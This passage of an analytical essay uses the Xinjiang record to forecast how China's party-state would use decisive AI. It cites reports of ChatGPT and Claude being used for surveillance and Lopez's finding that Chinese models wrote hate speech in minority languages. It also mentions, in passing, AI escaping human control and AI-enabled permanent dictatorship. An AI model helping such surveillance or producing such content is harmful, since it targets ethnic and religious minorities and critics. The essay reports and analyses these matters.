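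The user wanted help with the proposal, not with building the system. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any government body had used such a system. The case is therefore evidence only of a plan, but the plan is believable because police already use train bookings to stop petitioners like the Yang family from reaching Beijing, and local authorities outside Xinjiang have sought cameras that can pick out Uyghurs. Comparing bookings with a police list doesn't require a language model, and AI's only documented contribution was to the proposal.

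Another user asked for project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would search X, Facebook, TikTok and other foreign sites for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said the probe was for a government client, which OpenAI could not verify either. Other users tried to find out who funded an X account critical of Beijing and who organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT gave them only public information. OpenAI thought the activity looked like individuals using a chatbot rather than institutions adopting one on a large scale.

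Ben Nimmo, who leads these investigations at OpenAI, told CNN (in a story carried by KRDO) that the Party had long watched its population and now hoped AI would help it "get a little bit better". In February 2026 OpenAI described a more serious case. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded that the effort was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". Status reports are much better evidence of a working operation than a proposal. But the user's requests don't establish that the operation depended on AI, and ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

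### A religious affairs office that used Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published evidence of actual surveillance. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the users included a Chinese intelligence office concerned with religious affairs. One office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had previously taken "many teams of analysts".

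Chinese users also had Claude analyse social media posts, rate their political sensitivity and pick out possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. Other officials used it to write daily intelligence reports and search government surveillance databases. One state security bureau had written an internal manual on using AI in surveillance, which suggests the practice had spread beyond a few curious employees.

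These cases are evidence of use. The religious affairs office may also be evidence of an effect, because AI appears to have replaced a good deal of human labour there, as the scale argument predicts for desk work. However, the number of investigations does not measure how accurate they were or how many people the police went on to question.

Anthropic describes the cases it chose as the most notable and novel it has found, so they are not typical of how Chinese officials work. Outsiders cannot inspect the accounts, and the company is campaigning for tighter controls on Chinese AI. But the report also embarrasses Anthropic by showing that its own product helped the police of several authoritarian states, which makes it less likely that the company invented the cases.

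Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. This agrees with the record from Xinjiang, where officials decided which groups were suspect and the software helped find their members. But AI can let governments investigate many more people within the same groups. An office limited to 50 investigations a month will look at the most prominent unregistered preachers, but if it can run thousands, it can look at everyone who attends their services.

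Banning the accounts probably achieved little, because Chinese authorities can use capable open models made in China. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. Klein said some users moved to open-source models when Anthropic made its own too difficult to use. In Mali, where one consultant had used Claude to build a system for compiling dossiers from mobile phone data, the government ran the system on other models.

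### Policing, learning and producing

The Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in July 2026, gives officials more speech to police and more tensions to watch for. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk based on research by Oliver Lopez, a student at the University of Edinburgh, divide AI's part in enforcing it into three roles:

- Policing means finding, deleting and reporting content that undermines ethnic unity, and giving early warning of trouble.
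- Learning means acquiring enough data in minority languages to understand what people write and say in them.
- Producing means generating new material, both the content that the law wants people to see and intelligence on people whom the state wants to watch.

The roles support one another. The laboratory at Minzu University is mainly learning, and if it succeeds, the police will have better tools for reading Uyghur. The religious affairs office that used Claude was producing intelligence, which the police could use to decide whom to watch next. Someone who looked only for deleted posts would miss both the laboratory's work and the office's.

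Lopez tested how well Chinese models handle the policing role. Some wrote hate speech on request in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian, although Chinese law has banned inciting ethnic hatred online since 2017. Lopez and Ottinger conclude that the law requires more than AI can yet do, and that the commercial models people use do not yet reflect the state's progress in minority languages.

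The result is only partly reassuring. It shows that the developers' safeguards are weak in those languages, but a model that can write an insult in Kazakh must have some ability in the language. Police could ask the same model to sort through Kazakh messages, and it might do that tolerably well even though it fails to refuse a bad request. Mistakes did not stop officials from using the IJOP, and they would not necessarily stop officials from using this model.

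The article also argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. The million officials who visited homes in Xinjiang are a counterexample, and teachers, employers and neighbours can also enforce much of the law. AI would mainly make enforcement cheaper, especially online.

### Face recognition and personal data

China also has rules that restrict surveillance and AI, some stricter than their American equivalents. These rules are evidence against the idea that the party-state wants as much surveillance as possible, no matter who does it. For a forecast, it matters whether they bind the Party or only companies and local officials.

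The rules on face recognition came into force on 1 June 2025. A business may not make a face scan the only way for people to prove their identity if another method would work, and nobody may install face-recognition equipment in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. Organisations that store face data on 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities. These rules give people real protection against shops, landlords and employers.

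China's face-recognition rules allow cameras in public places when they are necessary for public security. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, issued the rules jointly with the internet regulator, so the main user of the cameras also helps decide when they are necessary. The rules don't apply to research or the training of algorithms, which leaves the companies that supply the police free to develop their products.

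The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 follows the same pattern. It requires companies to have a legal basis, usually consent, for handling people's data. It also requires state bodies to stay within their legal powers, but they do not need consent to handle data for their official duties, and they do not have to tell people they are doing so if that would interfere with those duties. If a state body breaks the law, a higher body or a government regulator is normally responsible for ordering a correction.

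This can restrain local officials whose superiors disapprove, like those in Zhengzhou who misused the health codes. It would not have restrained the IJOP, which the regional leadership had ordered everyone to use. Chinese courts have upheld a visitor's complaint against a safari park that demanded to scan his face, but Uyghurs whom the police had flagged had no comparable remedy.

### Workers, judges and human control

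Chinese tribunals have also protected workers whom employers tried to replace with AI. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company had automated the job of a man who collected map data and then dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's business decision, not the kind of unforeseen change that allows an employer to end a contract. A court in Hangzhou later ruled in favour of a worker who had refused a lower-paid post after AI took over his tasks.

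These rulings restrict employers, but they also serve the Party, because unemployed workers may protest. They are evidence that the authorities still worry about discontent among the majority and will make businesses pay to reduce it. They are weaker evidence of what the authorities would do if AI made such discontent harmless to them.

Officials often insist that AI must remain under human control, usually saying it should be "safe, reliable and controllable". In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every court to develop a competent AI system by 2025, but said that AI would only assist judges and never make rulings. The order also called for courts to keep expanding the uses of AI. In Shenzhen, AI now helps draft judgments in civil and commercial cases after a judge confirms the key information.

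Keeping a human in charge limits what an AI system can do. This could prevent some absurd errors, and it matters a great deal to anyone worried that AI systems might escape control. It limits the Party much less, because the Party appoints those humans and judges their performance. Officials had the final say over the people whom the IJOP flagged in June 2017, and they still sent most of them to camps.

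A rule that limited the Party would give some power to someone the Party does not control. Letting defence lawyers examine the 206 System and challenge its recommendations would be a modest start. Ryan and colleagues found that the state promotes AI for prosecutors and courts but makes no similar effort for the defence.

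## Turning the record into a forecast

The party-state already gives AI to prosecutors and offers nothing similar to defendants. People who agree about facts like this, and about the camps, still disagree about how the same government would use decisive AI capability. Some expect a permanent dictatorship. Others think rulers with nothing to fear might leave people alone, or that the US government would be no better. Most of these writers move from the record to a prediction in a sentence or two, and they disagree mainly about the steps they leave out.

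### The case for expecting permanent dictatorship

In January 2026, Amodei described four ways AI could strengthen a dictator: swarms of armed drones, surveillance of all communications, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice better than any human could give. The surveillance he describes goes far beyond the IJOP and might produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He puts China first because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.

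He thinks that even if several powers had strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could suppress its own population, because ordinary people would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with. His argument therefore doesn't depend on China overtaking the United States.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a starker case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, could replace soldiers and police with robots that never disobey, and so remove the risk of a coup or a revolt. He thinks such a dictatorship could be permanent, which no past one has been. As evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party might do, he cites the million Uyghurs in camps, the end of Hong Kong's freedoms and the censorship of text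 messages, but he admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions.

Xinjiang supports this argument less than it seems to. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it. If that is true, the danger comes from the power itself, and a government with a spotless record would be dangerous too. The camps matter to the forecast only if some governments would give in to that temptation more than others.

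Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 offers two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies hold a commanding lead in AI, and in the other, China is close behind or ahead and automated repression spreads. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls this a false choice in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking root around the world, and he compares the idea to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. He also found that technologies with very broad uses spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and Chinese businesses today use cloud computing at half the American rate.

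Ding's history is a good reason to doubt that a new model would give Beijing military dominance within weeks, but it is less reassuring about repression at home. A police force can adopt a technology before the rest of the economy does, and Xinjiang's leaders had officials across the region working from one database within about a year. Progress in AI has also sped up since Ding wrote. In September, Amodei cited the faster pace since the summer as a reason for slowing down.

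Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models turns into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Aschenbrenner answers with an analogy to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqi soldiers. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. The analogy holds only if AI can do decades of weapons research in those few years and factories can then build the resulting weapons. Bauschard also asks why, if AI became strong enough to outweigh everything else, the country that built it would still control it.

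### The argument that secure rulers would relax

A more hopeful forecast also assumes total control. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasons that rulers need to rule harshly only while they fear losing power. If everybody knew nobody could overthrow the government, a protest or a critical article would threaten it much less. Tiny drones could disable a person about to commit violence, so the police would have less reason to punish thoughts that might lead to it.

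OscarD objects that dictatorships have rarely loosened their control even when well established, and that free speech is not worth much if it can't change anything. On balance, OscarD still tentatively thinks the Party might allow somewhat more personal freedom than Chinese people have today.

This is a serious argument about the kind of repression that protects rulers, and the fall in new imprisonment in Xinjiang since 2019 fits it. But it does not explain the growth of Mandarin boarding schools, which are meant to build a single national identity as well as protect the government.

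OscarD concedes this when discussing minorities. He expects that if the Party controlled the far future, it would have assimilated minorities or they would be a tiny share of an enormous population, so their persecution would count for little in the total value of the future. For Uyghurs, this amounts to a prediction that the policy will succeed.

Under this mechanism, milder punishment would depend on closer surveillance, because a drone can stop an attacker in time only if something is watching everybody. Nothing would oblige the rulers to stay mild, since people who could not overthrow them would have no way to enforce a promise. A leader who is safe from the public may also still fear colleagues, so the kind of rivalry that gave Chen Quanguo a reason to prove his loyalty could continue long after protests had ended.

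OscarD thinks some relaxation is possible, but the essay concludes that an American lead would be better, for reasons that have little to do with Xinjiang. Open societies seem better at moral progress, American laboratories do more to prevent AI from escaping human control, and a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, which would leave both countries racing. Someone could accept or reject all of these reasons without taking a view on how harshly Beijing would rule.

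### Whether Washington would be any better

In a LessWrong question titled *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anyone had justified the common assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people can, would be safer with the US government than with the Chinese Communist Party. As a citizen of neither country, Tomás B. wanted to know what life would be like for a foreigner under each.

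Respondents gave several reasons to prefer Washington. One thought the police state in Xinjiang was larger and more intense than anything the United States had done to its own citizens. Others pointed to courts, a free press and elections, which give Americans a chance to change direction every few years. Chinese censorship would also make it harder for the world to learn about an accident or a reckless decision. On the other side, one respondent expected the Party to share the wealth from AI more equally, but another answered that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism".

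One of the most useful replies argued that people more often face decisions about whether China reaches AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve, and that hardly anyone chooses between AGI in America and AGI in China. Even if the record proved Beijing much worse than Washington, it would not settle how much those extra months were worth.

The author of a June 2026 LessWrong essay that linked to this discussion was more sceptical of the American side. He or she listed the US government's uses of AI in war, hacking and surveillance, and argued that the Party's obsession with staying in power might make it quicker to shut down an AI that threatened to escape control. The author still slightly favoured an American lead, but no longer thought a Chinese one would be much worse.

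That argument about control may be right, but it isn't about how a government would treat the people it rules. A government that is very good at keeping AI obedient can still treat its people very badly. Better control of AI increases that danger, because AI that never disobeys could not refuse an order to detain people. Xinjiang is evidence about how the Party treats people it distrusts, but it is hardly any evidence about how the Party would handle an AI it was losing control of.

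### Repression at home and aggression abroad

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs reply to Amodei, objects to inferring foreign danger from domestic repression. It argues that authoritarianism is internal to a country and that outsiders should ask whether the country is aggressive. By that test it finds the United States far worse than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. It also warns of a security dilemma, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive measures for preparations to attack. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility to Amodei's plan in September, though it might well have done so whatever his motives were.

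The camps in Xinjiang do not show that Beijing wants to rule distant countries such as Brazil. But China's peaceful record since its 1979 war with Vietnam is also weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. For most of that time China could not have fought a large war far from its borders, and the American navy stood in the way of the war it has openly prepared for, over Taiwan. In 1895 the United States had a small army and no overseas colonies, yet within four years it had taken Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

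China's domestic record is much better evidence about how it would rule Taiwan than about how it would rule Japan, because the Party would probably treat a conquered Taiwan as a disloyal region rather than a foreign country. Taiwan's 23 million people have their own elected government, but Beijing regards them as its own to govern, as it did the people of Hong Kong. In 2022 Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said on French television that Taiwan's people would need re-education after unification, though his remark alone doesn't show that Beijing has a plan to do this.

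### Willingness, capacity and constraint

Three terms help clarify most of these disputes. Willingness is what the rulers would do if nothing stood in their way. Capacity is what their tools, money and staff allow them to do. Constraint is whatever makes them hold back from something they want and are able to do, such as public anger, officials who refuse orders, or another country's army.

Decisive AI capability would, more or less by definition, increase a government's capacity to harm people and weaken the constraints on it. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the government's willingness to harm them, which nobody can observe directly. A government that leaves people alone may not want to harm them, may lack the means, or may be constrained from doing so, and its behaviour looks the same in all three cases. Past conduct is the best guide to willingness in cases where the government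 had ample means and few constraints.

Xinjiang in 2017 came close to that condition. No court could intervene, most Han people did not object, and the leadership was ready to pay for camps and a million visiting officials. The party-state's actions there were therefore fairly close to what its leaders wanted at the time, although quotas and frightened officials pushed up the number of people detained. Its milder treatment of Shanghai and Tokyo is much harder to interpret.

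| People ruled | Willingness | Capacity now | Constraint now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs, Tibetans and other distrusted groups | Strong evidence | Large but expensive | Weak |
| Han majority | Clear for organisers and petitioners, unclear for everyone else | Limited by staff | Moderate: public anger and the need for cooperation |
| People outside China | Little evidence, except on Taiwan and exiles | Small beyond China's borders | Strong: armies, nuclear weapons and trade |

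The forecast for distrusted groups is the firmest of the three. Decisive AI would make the party-state's control cheaper and harder to escape, and its leaders have shown they will impose such control even at great expense. The pressure on language, religion and family life would very probably continue. Mass detention is harder to predict. Secure rulers with accurate information might have no use for camps, but the record gives no reason to think they would let anyone refuse assimilation.

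AI would change the most for the Han, because it would weaken the two things that protect them now, the shortage of people to watch them and the state's need for public cooperation. But the record gives little reason to expect the internment of whole villages or age groups in a Han province such as Henan. The Party reserved that treatment for groups it believed had to change their identity, and it doesn't see the Han that way. It is more likely that the state would give anyone who begins to organise, over wages, a building project or a lost deposit, the attention it now keeps for key persons.

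The Han could also lose bargaining power without anyone going to prison. A government able to stop every gathering before it began would have had less reason to repay depositors at the Henan banks. Xu's finding that welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with better surveillance supports this. In this forecast, most Han people would live ordinary lives but have no way to make the government give them anything.

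The forecast for people outside China is the least certain. The record supports a prediction that Beijing would use better AI to identify its critics abroad and press their relatives, since it already does both. It supports a grimmer prediction for Taiwan. Evidence from Kashgar hardly helps in judging whether a China that nobody could resist would try to govern other countries or would be satisfied with their obedience on a few subjects.

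### A worked example with invented numbers

Arithmetic can show how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. This example uses the claim that, within ten years of gaining decisive AI, the party-state would punish large numbers of Han people for things they might do. All the numbers are invented, so the result is not an estimate of the real probability.

The calculation uses odds and likelihood ratios. Even odds, 1 to 1, mean a probability of 50 per cent. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 means the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. For example, the drop in the number of checkpoints in Xinjiang has a ratio of about 1 for the claim that control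 there has relaxed.

Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds and assigns these ratios:

- leaked police files on the detentions in Xinjiang: 3;
- testimony from former detainees: 2;
- Beijing's decision to stop towns from punishing residents through points schemes: 0.7.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.7 = 4.2, or odds of 4.2 to 1. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, which is 4.2 ÷ 5.2, or about 81 per cent.

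That answer is too high because it counts the files and the testimony separately, though both describe the same campaign. Counting them once, as a factor of 3, gives odds of 1 × 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and a probability of 2.1 ÷ 3.1 = 68 per cent, which is 13 percentage points lower.

Good testimony that the Xinjiang campaign happened adds nothing to the evidence the campaign itself provides. Suppose a campaign like it has a 60 per cent chance of happening under a government that would later repress the Han in this way, and a 20 per cent chance under one that would not. Knowing for certain that the campaign happened then multiplies the odds that the government is of the first kind by 60 ÷ 20 = 3. Learning this from files that prove it gives the same factor of 3.

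Now suppose that witnesses would come forward with such accounts 90 per cent of the time if the campaign was real and 15 per cent of the time if it was not. For a reader who had never seen the files, the testimony would be worth:

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2.

But in this example it can only help prove that the campaign happened. A reader who already knows that from the files learns nothing more about the Han, so the total stays at 3. Procurement records for the same camps or a fourth leak would not raise it either.

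Agreement between a hacked spreadsheet, a satellite image and a former prisoner was still valuable for establishing whether the camps existed and how many people they held, because each source could have been wrong for a different reason. Once that is settled, only evidence about a different decision can add much to the forecast. The suppression of Falun Gong is the best candidate, since another leader ordered it and most of its victims were Han. Hong Kong and Inner Mongolia add less, because Xi was in charge there too.

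The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. A second forecaster who began at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and accepted the same corrected ratios would finish at odds of 0.25 × 2.1 = 0.525, or 34 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about all the evidence from Xinjiang and still give answers of 68 and 34 per cent. They disagree about how governments in general behave when nobody can stop them, and they would have to study other countries to settle that.

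### What one campaign cannot establish

The evidence from Xinjiang comes from one leadership. In the 1980s the same Party let mosques reopen across the region and allowed far more teaching and publishing in Uyghur than it does now. Xi is 73, and nobody knows who will follow him or what that person will want. Normally this would be a reason to expect change eventually. But decisive AI might prevent later change by letting whoever is in power when it arrives stay there, so forecasting requires some view of who that would be.

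The record also comes from a single period. The camps filled a few years after a series of attacks, while governments around the world were treating Islamist terrorism as an emergency. Officials in the record never had AI that could distinguish people planning attacks from innocent people who had done something like buy a new phone.

No government has ever ruled without rivals, so there is no direct case to study. Xinjiang is the closest, since its people could not resist, but the leaders who ordered the camps still worried about foreign militants, Western pressure and one another. Without those fears, their aims might change as well as their methods. The secure-rulers argument depends on that possibility, which the record can neither confirm nor rule out.

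The record also can't show that another government would be better unless the same steps are applied to that government. For the United States, they give a mixed result. In 1942 it interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent without trial because of their ancestry, and some two-thirds of them were citizens. The Supreme Court upheld the policy two years later. A democracy at war was willing to detain nearly a whole community on its west coast for what some of its members might do. The camps closed within four years, and in 1988 Congress apologised and paid compensation, neither of which has any parallel in Xinjiang.

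More recent evidence concerns noncitizens. The Decoder reports that the immigration agency ICE uses software from Palantir, one of Anthropic's partners, to track down migrants. The publication also warns that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy in America. This tracking falls far short of mass internment. But courts and elections constrain the American government, and if AI weakened them, the forecast for the United States would also come to depend on the government's willingness to repress people.

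The same reasoning partly supports Current Affairs on foreign policy. Since 1991 the United States has faced fewer obstacles abroad than any other country, so its wars are fairly good evidence of what it is willing to do there. China has never had that much freedom to act abroad. We therefore have strong evidence about American conduct abroad and Chinese conduct at home, but much weaker evidence about American conduct at home and Chinese conduct abroad.

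### Signs that should change the forecast

A useful sign is much more likely under one forecast than under another. Many headline events fail this test, as do camera counts. Beijing would announce new police AI whether or not the police used it, and would promise "human control" whether or not the humans had orders to be lenient.

These signs would be more informative:

| Forecast | Signs of harsher rule | Signs of milder rule |
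|---|---|---|
| Distrusted groups | Courts extend the sentences of people due for release in 2027; penalties for teaching children Uyghur at home | Former prisoners choose their own work and travel freely; families refuse boarding school without trouble |
| Han majority | Software blocks travel or payments for people with no court order against them; watch lists grow while police numbers stay level | A court lets a defendant examine police software; officials concede to protesters and do not pursue the organisers later |
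| People outside China | Beijing threatens foreign critics who have no relatives in China; it uses a lead in AI to force concessions from a neighbour | Beijing accepts inspections of military AI in a field where it is ahead |

Restraint is most informative about officials' intentions when nobody is pressing them for it. If Beijing frees a well-known prisoner the week before a summit, it may only want something in return. If a county in Hotan stops supervising thousands of former prisoners unknown to foreign journalists, that is much better evidence that officials have changed their minds. A crackdown after a bombing would be expected, but new detentions in a quiet year would suggest that officials no longer need a threat to justify them.

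Among the controls on the Han, automatic penalties deserve the closest attention. The official objection to Zhengzhou's red codes was that local officials had acted without permission. That objection would no longer apply if the central government gave the police a general power to do the same to potential protesters. At first, who approved the power would matter more than how many people it affected.

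A forecaster can decide in advance how much each sign would shift the odds. In the invented example, the odds stood at 2.1 to 1. Suppose the forecaster had assigned a ratio of 0.5 to the police obeying a Chinese court's order to disclose how their software had picked out a defendant. If that happened, the odds would fall to 1.05 to 1, and the probability from 68 to 51 per cent. If the police ignored the order, the ratio would be close to 1, because under both forecasts we would expect such a ruling not to bind them.
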